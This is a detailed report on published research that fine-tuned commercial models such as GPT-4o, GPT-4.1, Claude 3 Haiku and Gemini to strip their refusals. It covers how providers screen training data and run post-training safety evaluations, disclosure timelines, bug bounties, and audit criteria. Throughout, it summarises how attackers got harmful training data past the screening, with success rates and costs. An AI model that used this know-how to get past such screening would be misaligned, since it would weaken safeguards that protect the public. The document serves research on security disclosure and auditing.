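Another possibility is selection. Bowen and colleagues' results from 2024 show that OpenAI was already blocking some fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o that failed its post-training safety evaluation. Researchers can test only the models that passed, so those models should on average refuse more than the full set OpenAI trained. Selection can't be the full explanation, because a model that answered 57% of plain harmful requests also passed.

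An outsider might be able to distinguish some of these explanations. A filter can leave an answer unfinished, and at least one answer in this study did break off, whereas a model trained on extra safety examples would refuse in its own words. Selection would show up as a share of blocked jobs. Kazdan and colleagues report the final rates but don't break them down this way, so the entries for output filters and added safety examples must stay "unknown".

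### What have the providers themselves disclosed?

Providers' own statements confirm some of the table's entries. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on its own models, "including all fine-tuned models". This statement supports the entry for post-training safety evaluation but doesn't give the date the checks began.

Customers' job logs contain more detail. In February 2026, a customer posted a log for GPT-4.1 mini in the thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI's service finished training the new model and then began "evaluating model against our usage policies". Eleven minutes later it retried a test called "refusals_v3" because of an internal error. It tried a third time half an hour after that, and then the job failed. In May, another customer reported the same failure in the thread *refusals_v3 moderation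 eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, twice with GPT-4.1 nano and once with GPT-4o mini.

The name suggests that the test checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and that there were presumably at least two earlier versions. According to an error message in the thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, from October 2025, the test broke down in the category "hate". Another customer mentions "illicit" and "sexual". These categories fit the list in OpenAI's guide. The logs also confirm that the evaluation takes place after training, as Bowen and colleagues had found in 2024. They don't show the test requests or how strict the thresholds are.

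Several customers in the February thread got the same error with completely different datasets, which they described as harmless. A researcher who submitted harmful data that week and recorded only that the job had failed might have concluded that OpenAI had caught an attack, when its test had actually crashed. Studies that count blocked jobs are therefore more reliable if they also record the reason the service gave.

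The logs reveal less about training-data screening. They show a file validation step, which took seven seconds in the February job, but no separate content check. OpenAI may screen the data during this step or without logging it.

Customers' complaints suggest that the screening differs from the public moderation tool. OpenAI's *fine tuning problems*, a list of forum threads, includes one from August 2025 about a file that the service rejected even though it had passed the public tool. Another, from July, is about inconsistent blocking. In 2023, by contrast, the service accepted data that the public tool partly flagged. The customers may be wrong about how harmless their data was, but their reports and the researchers' results together make it unlikely that OpenAI just runs the public tool on each file. Someone who uses that tool to estimate how much the service would catch could therefore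 guess too high or too low.

An error message in AWS's documentation supports the finding that Bedrock screens customization jobs. Google's documentation describes filters on answers, which is compatible with the finding that Vertex AI did not screen training data.

Microsoft has published more about its safeguards than the other companies have about theirs. It says that it doesn't charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data, and that it tests fine-tuned models the same way as its base models. None of the studies in the table attacked the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, so they neither support nor contradict its account.

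## How did the testers get access, and how were providers told?

Any developer could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023, but testers needed OpenAI's consent to fine-tune GPT-4. Two of the early teams got that consent by working with the company. Most later teams used the services as ordinary customers.

In four of the eight papers below, the main text doesn't mention whether the researchers told the provider. They may have reported the flaw privately without writing about it.

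| Study | Access | Who paid | Notice to the provider | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | OpenAI's public service | OpenAI research credits, plus grants | OpenAI told before publication | Discussions with OpenAI; no confirmed change |
| Zhan and colleagues, November 2023 | Red-teaming with OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, in part | OpenAI told; length of notice not given | New filters, according to the researchers |
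| Pelrine and colleagues, December 2023 | OpenAI's service, including GPT-4; route not stated | OpenAI credits | Not mentioned in the main text | None mentioned |
| Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 | Early access through OpenAI's red-teaming programme | Credits from OpenAI, FAR AI and Ethan Perez, plus grants | More than 90 days | Worked with the researchers; no fix reported |
| Bowen and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI's service | FAR AI | Not mentioned in the main text | None mentioned |
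| Kazdan and colleagues, February 2025 | OpenAI's service and Amazon Bedrock | Not stated | OpenAI told on 17 January 2025; Anthropic also told | OpenAI paid a bounty; both companies allowed publication |
| Davies and colleagues, February 2025 | OpenAI's service | Not stated | Not mentioned in the main text | None mentioned |
| Murphy and colleagues, July 2025 | OpenAI's service, Vertex AI and Bedrock | FAR AI | Not mentioned in the main text | None mentioned |

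### Who gave access, and who paid?

OpenAI's red-teaming programme gave Halawi and colleagues early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, and they worked closely with the company throughout. Zhan and colleagues had a similar arrangement. They fine-tuned GPT-4 even though, as they write in their cost estimate, OpenAI did not directly support this at the time. Few ordinary customers could have repeated either test then.

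Access by invitation also limits what a test can show. OpenAI knew these teams would try to attack its service, so their results can't show whether it would have noticed a stranger doing the same and closed the account.

It is less clear how Pelrine and colleagues got access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. They thank OpenAI for credits (prepaid use of its services) but don't mention an invitation. They may have applied to the experimental programme that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Later teams from their nonprofit, FAR AI, also fine-tuned GPT-4, although Halawi and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that only trusted commercial partners could do so. FAR AI may have kept its earlier access, or OpenAI may have loosened the restriction.

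Credits matter more for some attacks than for others. Qi and colleagues' smallest attack cost less than $0.20, which any student could have paid. Halawi and colleagues' main method trained on about 22 million tokens. At the price that Zhan and colleagues assumed for GPT-4 ($0.24 per 1,000 tokens), one run would have cost about $5,300, and Halawi and colleagues trained several variants. A university group would have had trouble paying for this without help from OpenAI and others.

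A small budget can also affect the result. Kazdan and colleagues limited themselves to about $100 of training on GPT-4o, enough for 1,000 examples, but used up to 5,000 on open models, where their attack became stronger with more data. An attacker with a few hundred dollars might therefore have exceeded the 57% they report for GPT-4o.

FAR AI paid for Murphy and colleagues' study with money that no donor had earmarked for a particular purpose. A fine-tuning job on a commercial service cost about $50 on average. The nonprofit also funded Bowen and colleagues' work, gave credits to Halawi and colleagues, and employed one of Kazdan's co-authors. Counting Pelrine and colleagues' paper, it had a part in five of the eight studies. Much public knowledge of these safeguards therefore depends on one organisation's willingness to keep testing them.

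Other AI companies appear in the acknowledgements too. Members of Halawi's team had fellowships or awards from Meta, Apple and Google, and some of their credits came from Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic. One of Qi's co-authors had a grant from a joint initiative of Amazon and Virginia Tech. Such support is common in machine learning, and nothing in either paper suggests that these companies commissioned the attacks.

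### What did the researchers tell the providers?

Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publishing, though they don't say how long before. They expected that OpenAI might respond by adding safeguards, which might prevent other researchers from reproducing the attack. They accepted this for the sake of safer models. If a later attempt to reproduce one of these attacks fails, the reason may therefore be that the provider added safeguards after being told about it.

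Halawi and colleagues gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice before publishing. Kazdan and colleagues gave less notice but recorded their disclosure in the most detail. They first told OpenAI about the flaw on 17 January 2025 and filed an official security report on 23 January. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid them a bounty on 21 February. Their paper is also dated February, so OpenAI had at most six weeks between the first report and publication.

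OpenAI didn't object to the short notice. Someone at the company endorsed a statement that its fine-tuning team had seen the work, understood the vulnerability and given permission to publish. Anthropic endorsed a similar statement about the attack on Claude 3 Haiku.

The researchers attacked Claude through Amazon's service, but they don't name Amazon among those they told about the attack. Anthropic may have passed the report on. If Amazon designed the screening that accepted the data, Anthropic might not have been able to change it alone.

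Four of the papers don't mention notifying providers. However, in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR AI describes telling Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a different test, which measured whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. The nonprofit may also have told providers about its fine-tuning attacks.

The companies could also have learned about these attacks from FAR AI's earlier publications. Murphy and colleagues described an early version of their findings in a February 2025 blog post, five months before the full paper. The full paper includes attacks on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that April, so OpenAI's service was still accepting this kind of data at least two months after the post. A blog post isn't the same as a private report with technical details, but it makes it unlikely that the delay was due to OpenAI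 not knowing about the problem.

### Which changes did the providers confirm?

The statements in Kazdan and colleagues' paper are the clearest confirmation in the eight studies, because OpenAI and Anthropic both approved the wording. They confirm only that the two companies understood the vulnerability. Neither statement mentions a fix, and OpenAI's bounty doesn't imply one, since a company can pay for a report of a flaw it can't yet remove.

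The evidence that OpenAI added filters after Zhan and colleagues' report is weaker, since it comes only from the researchers. But they were working with OpenAI at the time, so they were in a good position to know.

Most other changes are inferred from later refusals, such as those reported by Pelrine and colleagues in December 2023 and by Murphy and colleagues in 2025. These refusals are good evidence that OpenAI changed something, but they don't show whether a paper prompted the change.

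It is also unclear whether the research led OpenAI to test fine-tuned models. Qi and colleagues recommended such tests in October 2023. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI had them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in 2024 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The order of events suggests that the research had some influence, but testing a model before releasing it to a customer is an obvious precaution, and OpenAI could have planned it anyway.

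The evidence that a report led to a change is stronger for the Gemini API. Google restricted the API's training settings in April 2025, in a way that closely matched what Labunets and colleagues had reported to it some months earlier. But OpenAI had tightened one of the same settings without a report from them, so a close match in time and content doesn't prove that a report caused a change.

The cause is even harder to identify when the comparison is between different models. After FAR AI reported its persuasion results, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model that attempted harmful persuasion far less often, and some rates fell by over 50 percentage points. FAR AI found this encouraging. Google's was an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were new models that differed from their predecessors in many ways. Their developers may have worked on this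 behaviour before hearing from FAR AI.

### Why does a notice period fit these attacks badly?

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company first and keeps the details secret for a set time, often 90 days, so the company can write a fix and get it to users. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, because the researcher will publish whether or not the fix is ready.

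*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) follows this custom for flaws in systems that let AI agents make purchases. The researchers told three organisations, including Google, about the flaws on 6 July 2026 and scheduled the full details for release on 4 October, 90 days later. They published the paper in July but left out the attack code and the exact location of the flaws.

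The custom of notifying providers before publication works best when they can fix the flaw, though even then some may not act. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a way for an eavesdropper to learn about encrypted conversations with AI models without breaking the encryption. The researchers told 28 providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

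It is hard to say what a provider should have done about a fine-tuning attack by the deadline. It can block the data a researcher reports, but other data will have the same effect. In December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues found that OpenAI's service blocked Zhan and colleagues' data but was still vulnerable to every attack in the Pelrine paper. Davies and colleagues argue that checking examples one at a time cannot stop every attack of this kind, and Murphy and colleagues admit that they have no solution.

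A notice period can achieve little, as Halawi and colleagues' attack shows. They had told OpenAI about it by March 2024. When they published in June, they wrote that the public couldn't use the attack because OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4. Two months later, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a newer model, to developers on every paid tier. In February 2025, about a year after OpenAI was notified, Davies and colleagues reported that they had used both versions of the attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, one of them with less data because of the screening. Egler and colleagues later got both versions past the safeguards for GPT-4.1.

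A hosted service is easier to protect than ordinary software in one respect, because the provider can change a check for all customers at once without anyone installing an update. The provider can also stop the attacks completely by closing the service or limiting it to customers it trusts. Halawi and colleagues suggest such limits for models far more capable than the open models available at the time. However, no complete fix leaves fine-tuning open to everybody, and a company is unlikely to turn away all its other customers because of one report.

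Researchers disagree about how fixable such flaws are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers a prompt-based attack reported to Anthropic and OpenAI, calls jailbreaks "inherently complex to fix". Both views are plausible if "fix" means different things. A company can often block one known jailbreak fairly quickly, but making the model resist all similar ones is much harder. The history of fine-tuning attacks fits this distinction.

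### Should researchers publish anyway?

Halawi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that publishing early makes companies more likely to release future models safely. This argument is most persuasive for attacks that others would soon find themselves. For example, a determined attacker could probably have come up with Bowen and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o, which took one researcher about a day.

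Publication also reaches people a private report wouldn't. Kazdan and colleagues published partly to warn other providers, since an attack that works on one company's service may work on another's. Lawmakers can also use the results. Qi and colleagues point out that a 2023 US proposal emphasised testing models before release, which would miss changes customers make afterwards.

The case for publishing seems strongest for the finding that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren can cause this by accident, and Qi and colleagues say such a company should invest in its own safety measures rather than rely on the original model's. It can do so only if it knows about the problem. If researchers told only OpenAI, the customers at risk would depend on OpenAI to pass on the warning.

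The main argument against publishing is that it teaches attackers what to do before the flaw is fixed. This is a serious concern, and the studies support it. At OpenAI and Amazon in 2025, some attacks succeeded where others failed partly because they used knowledge that other researchers had published.

The harm from publishing an attack on a commercial fine-tuning service depends on what else an attacker could use. Someone who can download an equally capable open model can fine-tune it without any provider watching, so they don't need the service. Murphy and colleagues found that the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a strong open model, were also easy to remove. Publication is most dangerous when the models customers can fine-tune through the service are much more capable than open ones.

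Davies and colleagues defend their own publication on narrower grounds. They don't think their attack is the most practical, so they expect it to add little risk in the short term. They also think that showing the limits of a defence stops providers from relying on it too much. These arguments are reasonable for their method, which mainly gets models to answer multiple-choice questions, but would be weaker for the attacks that made models answer almost any harmful request in plain English.

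Researchers can also withhold some of the material when they publish their findings. Qi and colleagues withheld their test requests and nearly all of the models' answers, but planned to release their code. They reasoned that the code would give attackers little help, since even normal fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Davies and colleagues withheld their questions about explosives and invited researchers who wanted to repeat the work to contact them. Bowen and colleagues didn't release their fine-tuned models.

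Pelrine and colleagues went further and published their training data, as did Murphy and colleagues, who included it in a set of tools that developers can use to test their own services. Publishing the data lets providers check their screening against known attacks and lets other researchers verify the results, but attackers can use the same files. Sharing them on request, as Davies and colleagues do, would preserve most of the benefit at a lower risk, although someone would have to decide which requests to trust. The public doesn't need the training data to learn that a service accepted it or how the model behaved afterwards.

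Asking the provider for permission to publish, as Kazdan and colleagues did, avoids a fixed deadline and lets the company object if publication would be especially dangerous. But a company could also refuse because the findings are embarrassing. Researchers would then have to decide whether to publish against its wishes, and they might depend on the same company for access for their next test.

### Do bug bounties and safe harbours cover these findings?

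A bug bounty is a reward a company pays to outsiders who report flaws under its rules. Many companies wrote their rules for ordinary software, where a typical flaw lets an intruder read private data or take over an account. A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests doesn't fit this description well, because the customer produced it by using the service as designed.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines the bounty and disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 46 of them (17%) had taken steps to encourage reports of flaws in AI systems. Of these, some treated AI flaws as a separate kind of security problem, others added them to their existing list, and a few offered no reward but provided another channel for reports. Across all 264 vendors, the most common approach was to leave the policy without any update for AI. Some vendors explicitly excluded AI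 flaws or had no published policy.

OpenAI's payment to Kazdan and colleagues shows that at least one fine-tuning attack qualified for a reward in early 2025. Later attacks might not qualify, since it is unclear from one payment whether OpenAI treats all such attacks as security flaws or judged this one individually.

People who report other kinds of jailbreak have had a less orderly process. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* describes its authors' attempts to report their findings in 2026. They wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and May, and also emailed individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses they found on papers. They sent OpenAI a content report through a web form and gave a full transcript to its support staff, who thanked them and passed the findings to the responsible teams.

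The same researchers note that jailbreaks rarely have explicit bounties and don't receive CVE numbers, the identifiers that let anyone look up a known software flaw in a public catalogue. Without such a record for fine-tuning attacks, outsiders have to compare papers to work out whether a provider has dealt with an older attack.

A bounty may also leave a researcher unprotected during the test. A company can address this by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules. Testers of fine-tuning services especially need one, because they can't check the screening without uploading data that the provider forbids. Kazdan and colleagues note that OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated suspicious activity. Halawi's and Zhan's teams had OpenAI's agreement before they began. The permission Kazdan and colleagues describe was for publication, and they received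 it after the attack had worked.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. They want the companies to adopt disclosure rules like those in cybersecurity. Gleave has an interest here, since he runs FAR AI and co-wrote three of the studies in the table. But his organisation has also received credits from OpenAI and reported results to three leading developers. If he considers the existing channels unreliable, a student who finds their first flaw will probably find them harder to use.

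## How well do these studies meet the standards of an audit?

None of these studies is an audit by the usual definitions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations. By convention, a third-party audit is also commissioned from an independent party. Tests that academics, journalists and nonprofits run on their own initiative don't usually count, although Raji and colleagues credit them with exposing serious faults in AI systems.

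In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing more narrowly, as rigorous checks based on "deep, secure access to non-public information" about an AI developer. They write that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist.

The reliability of the results matters more than whether the studies are called audits. Both papers draw on older fields such as financial auditing and food inspection, and most of their criteria for audits also make sense for a test that nobody commissioned.

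| Criterion | Meaning for a test of a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|
| Independence | The provider doesn't choose or pay the tester and has no say in the conclusions |
| Stated standard | The tester compares the results with expectations set beforehand |
| Access | The tester can see enough of the service to support the conclusions |
| Coverage | The test includes the services, models, data and safeguards that the conclusions are about |
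| Repeatability | Somebody else can run the test again and check the result |
| Reporting and follow-up | The tester publishes the findings, the provider responds, and somebody tests again |

### Independence

Auditors tend to be lenient towards the people who pay them. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. They also cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspectors favour lenient ones.

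The fine-tuning researchers chose their own targets and questions, and they published conclusions unfavourable to the providers. In this respect they were more independent than most commissioned auditors. However, some of them relied on OpenAI for credits or early access. Nothing in the papers suggests that this help depended on the results, but a team that hopes to test a company's future models has a reason to soften its criticism, since, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an auditor may fear losing access after an unfavourable finding.

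The published results show little sign that ties to OpenAI influenced researchers. OpenAI gave Halawi and colleagues early access, and they still questioned whether any company can secure a fine-tuning service against sophisticated attackers. If such ties did have an effect, it is more likely to be in what researchers chose not to test or publish, which outsiders can't see.

The invitations also made some of the tests possible. When Halawi's team attacked GPT-4, most outsiders couldn't fine-tune it at all, so a test without ties to OpenAI wasn't realistic. An invitation lowers the legal risk too. Raji and colleagues describe how New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order. The ties seem acceptable as long as the researchers disclose them, as Halawi's team did on the first page of its paper.

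Murphy and colleagues came closest to full independence, since they paid with their nonprofit's unrestricted money and tested services that were open to customers. But a nonprofit that works on AI risks benefits from the attention a dramatic failure brings, which may push it towards harsh findings. Competition between companies could have a similar effect. In Egler and colleagues' study, three researchers got eight attacks past OpenAI's checks, and one of them worked at Anthropic, a competitor. There is no sign that this affected the results, but an audit firm would have to declare the connection.

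### A stated standard

Qi and colleagues set the clearest standard. They based their test requests on OpenAI's and Meta's own policies, so their harmful-answer rate shows how often a model helped with something a developer's terms forbid. As far as they knew, no earlier test had consistently covered these prohibited uses.

Many later studies used general lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench. These lists make it easier to compare papers, but a provider can object that some of the requests don't break its rules. For example, Zhan and colleagues' test included a request for an article promoting gambling.

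Even a list based on a company's policy lacks a pass mark, because the policy defines what is forbidden but not how many harmful answers are too many. According to Brundage and colleagues, the field has no accepted criteria detailed enough for audits. Most of the studies instead compare the fine-tuned model with the original. That comparison is a fair test of OpenAI's stated aim in 2023 of preserving the default model's safety features.

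Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This is difficult for someone attacking a service, who has to change the data whenever the service refuses it. Murphy and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using wider confidence intervals when they ranked their most effective method. The wider intervals allow for the winner's curse, in which the best score among many methods is probably inflated by luck.

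### Access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

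A fine-tuning customer can change the model's weights, which is impossible with ordinary black-box access, but can't see them or inspect the safeguards around the model. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box testers can't study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system, which is why so many of OpenAI's, Google's and Amazon's safeguards are still listed as "unknown".

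*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box tests, arguing that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs and that the results reliably show how the system would behave in practice. This also applies to fine-tuning services, because a researcher who submits data as a customer tests the whole service as it runs that day, including any safeguards the provider has never mentioned. The studies had enough access to show that a service accepted certain data and released a model that answered harmful requests, but not enough to show how well each safeguard worked.

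### Coverage and repeatability

An audit can describe one system accurately and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this mistake portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine a company's most visible model and overlook riskier ones. They list models fine-tuned for particular customers among those an audit might miss. The attack studies do examine fine-tuned models, but they can also overlook riskier ones. A researcher who tested only GPT-4 in December 2023 would have missed that OpenAI was still accepting openly harmful data for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

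Together, the studies cover OpenAI's training-data screening well but most other safeguards poorly. They contain very little about account monitoring, and few compare providers. They also test a narrow range of harms. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on harmful questions and answers, mainly from a single dataset, and didn't test agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions.

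The studies do better on repeatability. Qi and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout, and several teams published their code or training data.

Nobody can repeat a test on a service that has since changed or closed, but saved answers partly solve this problem. To compare their attack on GPT-4 with Halawi and colleagues' attack, Murphy and colleagues reused the answers from Halawi's fine-tuned models and scored both sets themselves. If researchers keep a model's answers, others can recheck the harmful-answer rate even after the model is gone, though they can't recheck whether the service would have accepted the fine-tuning data.

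Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. For a fine-tuning study, these would include the model version, the date of the test and the type of account. The studies usually name the version but often leave out the date. Outsiders can't reliably tell when a conclusion has expired, because providers don't have to announce changes to their checks.

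### Reporting and follow-up

The researchers published their findings in far more detail than is common in commissioned audits, and anyone can read them. Raji and colleagues describe an audit in which HireVue, a company that sells AI tools for job interviews, controlled how the results were released. Some readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them.

Brundage and colleagues want the audited company to have a chance to correct factual errors, and want the final report to record its response. Kazdan and colleagues came closest by including statements that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Most of the other papers give only the researchers' account, so a reader can't tell whether the provider would dispute any of it.

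The studies do worst on follow-up. Nothing requires providers to act on the findings or researchers to return and check. Repeat tests can be valuable, as Raji and colleagues show with Facebook, which had said that it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements. Repeated audits revealed that it was still doing so.

Some fine-tuning services have been retested, but mostly as a by-product of other work. Researchers tried older attacks on newer models to compare them with their own method, which is how outsiders learned that Halawi and colleagues' attack still worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An attack that nobody needs for a comparison may never be retested.

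### Can a search for failures measure a safeguard?

The literature as a whole would overrepresent successful attacks even if every study met all six criteria, because most of these researchers were looking for a way past the safeguards and published when they found one. Suppose, hypothetically, that several teams try 50 kinds of harmful data and a service stops 47 of them. If only the three successful attacks are published, the service will have failed every published test despite stopping 94% of the attempts.

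Some papers report failures. Halawi and colleagues describe their unsuccessful attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Kazdan and colleagues list three older methods that didn't work on GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues give the outcome of all 30 of their jobs, the best reporting in these studies. More often, a paper mentions that early attempts failed but doesn't say how many.

The papers also don't measure how often a service refuses honest customers. Without this figure, a low rate of successful attacks says little, because a service that refused every job would stop every attack. Egler and colleagues' results for their own auditing agent show how the two kinds of error depend on each other:

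| Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 56.2% |
| 5% | 60.1% |

Allowing 5% false alarms instead of 1% catches few additional attacks. Nobody has published a table like this for the checks that OpenAI, Google or Amazon run.

There is only limited evidence on how often the services block harmless jobs. Six of Bowen and colleagues' jobs contained only book passages or secure code, and OpenAI blocked three of them. With so few jobs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and long book passages aren't typical customer data. Bedrock's refusal of Murphy and colleagues' filler text and the complaints on OpenAI's forum also suggest that harmless jobs get blocked, but people whose jobs went smoothly have little reason to post.

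Outsiders could have measured false refusals fairly cheaply. If a researcher submitted 300 varied, harmless datasets and the service accepted all of them, the true refusal rate for such data would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This would cost about $15,000 at the average of $50 per job that Murphy and colleagues report. Nobody has written such a paper, perhaps because it would be less exciting than one about a successful attack. The result would be only an estimate, because public datasets differ from the private files that companies upload.

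Because of these gaps, the studies can't give an overall error rate for any provider's safeguards, but they can show that a safeguard failed. If a company claims that its screening keeps harmful data out, a single accepted harmful file disproves the claim, however many other files the company refused. Casper and colleagues note that black-box tests in general can show that failures exist but not that there are none. Murphy and colleagues add that a defender has to block every route while an attacker needs only one. Selective reporting therefore does little to weaken these papers' central finding that skilled outsiders repeatedly got past the checks.

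How much a successful attack disproves depends on what the provider claimed. OpenAI's aim of preserving the model's safety features was specific enough that an attack could show it had not been met. But if a provider promises only to make misuse harder, none of the results in these papers would disprove its claim.

A successful attack also doesn't show how often real misuse gets through. Let $q$ be the share of malicious customers who know a method that works. If $a_1$ is the chance that the service accepts their job and releases the model, and $a_0$ is the same chance for all other malicious customers, then

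$$P(\text{malicious job gets through}) = q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_0$$

For OpenAI's newer models, $a_1$ seems to have been close to 1 and $a_0$ close to 0, so a malicious job's chance of getting through is roughly $q$. If one malicious customer in 50 knows a working method, about 2% of malicious jobs get through. The papers contain no information about $q$, though publishing a method probably raises it.

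### What could a commissioned audit add?

A commissioned auditor could directly examine what outsiders have to infer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and can switch its safety classifiers on and off. At the next, they can remove and examine every safeguard, read samples of training and testing logs, and interview staff.

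With access to the provider's systems, an auditor could quickly settle several questions about fine-tuning services. The auditor could measure the effect of an output filter by sending the same requests to a fine-tuned model with the filter on and then off. If the model answered 57% of harmful requests with the filter on and 80% with it off, the filter would account for the difference. The auditor could also read the screening threshold instead of estimating it from accepted files.

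An auditor with access to a service's logs could measure false refusals. Suppose the service had refused 1,000 of its last 100,000 jobs, and the auditor checked a random 200 of the refused files and found that 120 came from honest customers. About 600 of the 1,000 refusals would then be mistakes, or roughly 0.6% of all jobs from honest customers.

Missed attacks would be harder to count, even with full access. If 1 in every 1,000 jobs were malicious, a random sample of 300 accepted jobs would probably contain none. An auditor would still have to submit known attacks, much as the academic researchers did.

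Commissioned audits also have weaknesses that the independent studies avoid. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. The company also knows when the audit is happening. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals that patients found cleaner during inspection periods. A researcher who signs up as an ordinary customer doesn't alert the company to the test.

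From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An audit of a developer may not cover every fine-tuning service that offers its models. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a company doesn't count as a developer just because it hosts fine-tuning for customers. An audit of Anthropic could therefore leave out screening that Amazon runs on Bedrock. A customer who uploads a file to Bedrock tests that screening without having to know which company is responsible for it.

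## Why do so few studies compare providers?

Much of the public evidence about commercial fine-tuning services comes from eight studies, one each led by Qi, Zhan, Pelrine, Halawi, Bowen, Davies, Kazdan and Murphy. All eight attacked OpenAI's service, and six attacked no other commercial service. Kazdan and colleagues also attacked Amazon Bedrock, and only Murphy and colleagues covered three providers.

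These eight studies are only a sample of the published attacks. They don't include, for instance, the work of Labunets and colleagues, who attacked only Google's service, or Vaugrante and colleagues, who trained both OpenAI's and Google's models. The eight studies' choices of provider also weren't all independent, because the nonprofit FAR AI was involved in five of them. A complete search might change the proportions, but a reader who wants to compare Google's or Amazon's safeguards with OpenAI's would probably still find very little.

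The researchers give some of the reasons in their papers. Other reasons are inferences from the way they worked.

### Were there other services to test?

At first there were few providers to compare. In December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 was the only public frontier model with the features they were attacking, which included fine-tuning. This is the clearest reason any of the eight papers gives for testing only one company. It doesn't fully explain Qi and colleagues' choice, because they attacked the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo that autumn. Google already let customers tune PaLM 2, so the researchers could also have tested a second company's model.

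The limited availability of fine-tuning services explains the lack of comparisons less well for later studies. Halawi and colleagues finished their tests by about March 2024, just before Google made Gemini 1.0 Pro tunable. Bowen's team fine-tuned GPT-4o later that year, when Gemini was already tunable. By the time Davies and colleagues published in February 2025, Google had offered tuning of Gemini 1.5 Pro for more than four months, and Claude 3 Haiku had been generally available for tuning on Bedrock for three months.

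Claude 3 Haiku was not a very attractive target, though. AWS promoted it as fast and affordable, and it was already old. The date in Amazon's name for Haiku is 7 March 2024. The date for an updated version of the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 22 October 2024, ten days before AWS made Haiku tuning generally available. A researcher who wanted to show that a leading model could lose its safeguards would have had little reason to choose Haiku, although no team says it avoided the model for this reason.

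### Was it too expensive?

Murphy and colleagues report that a job on a commercial service cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Kazdan and colleagues give a cost of about $85 for one run. Both teams say cost limited their experiments.

However, these statements are about the number of experiments, not the number of providers. Murphy's design needed about 16 training jobs per model because the team tried many forms of harmful example. At $50 per job, that is about $800 per model, or $5,600 for the seven models the team tested in full. A team that only wanted to know whether a second service would accept its best file would have had to pay for only one job.

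Training also became cheaper. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o in August 2024, it charged $25 per million tokens, about a tenth of the price Zhan and colleagues had assumed for GPT-4. At that price, one run of Halawi and colleagues' main method would have cost about $550 instead of $5,300. Cost can explain why the comparisons are small, but not why most teams didn't compare providers at all.

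The researchers' time may be a bigger obstacle than the fees. A file that passes one company's checks can fail another's, as Murphy's team found when Bedrock rejected their filler text. Researchers then have to find a version that works, and no paper reports how many hours this took.

### Do the services allow the same test?

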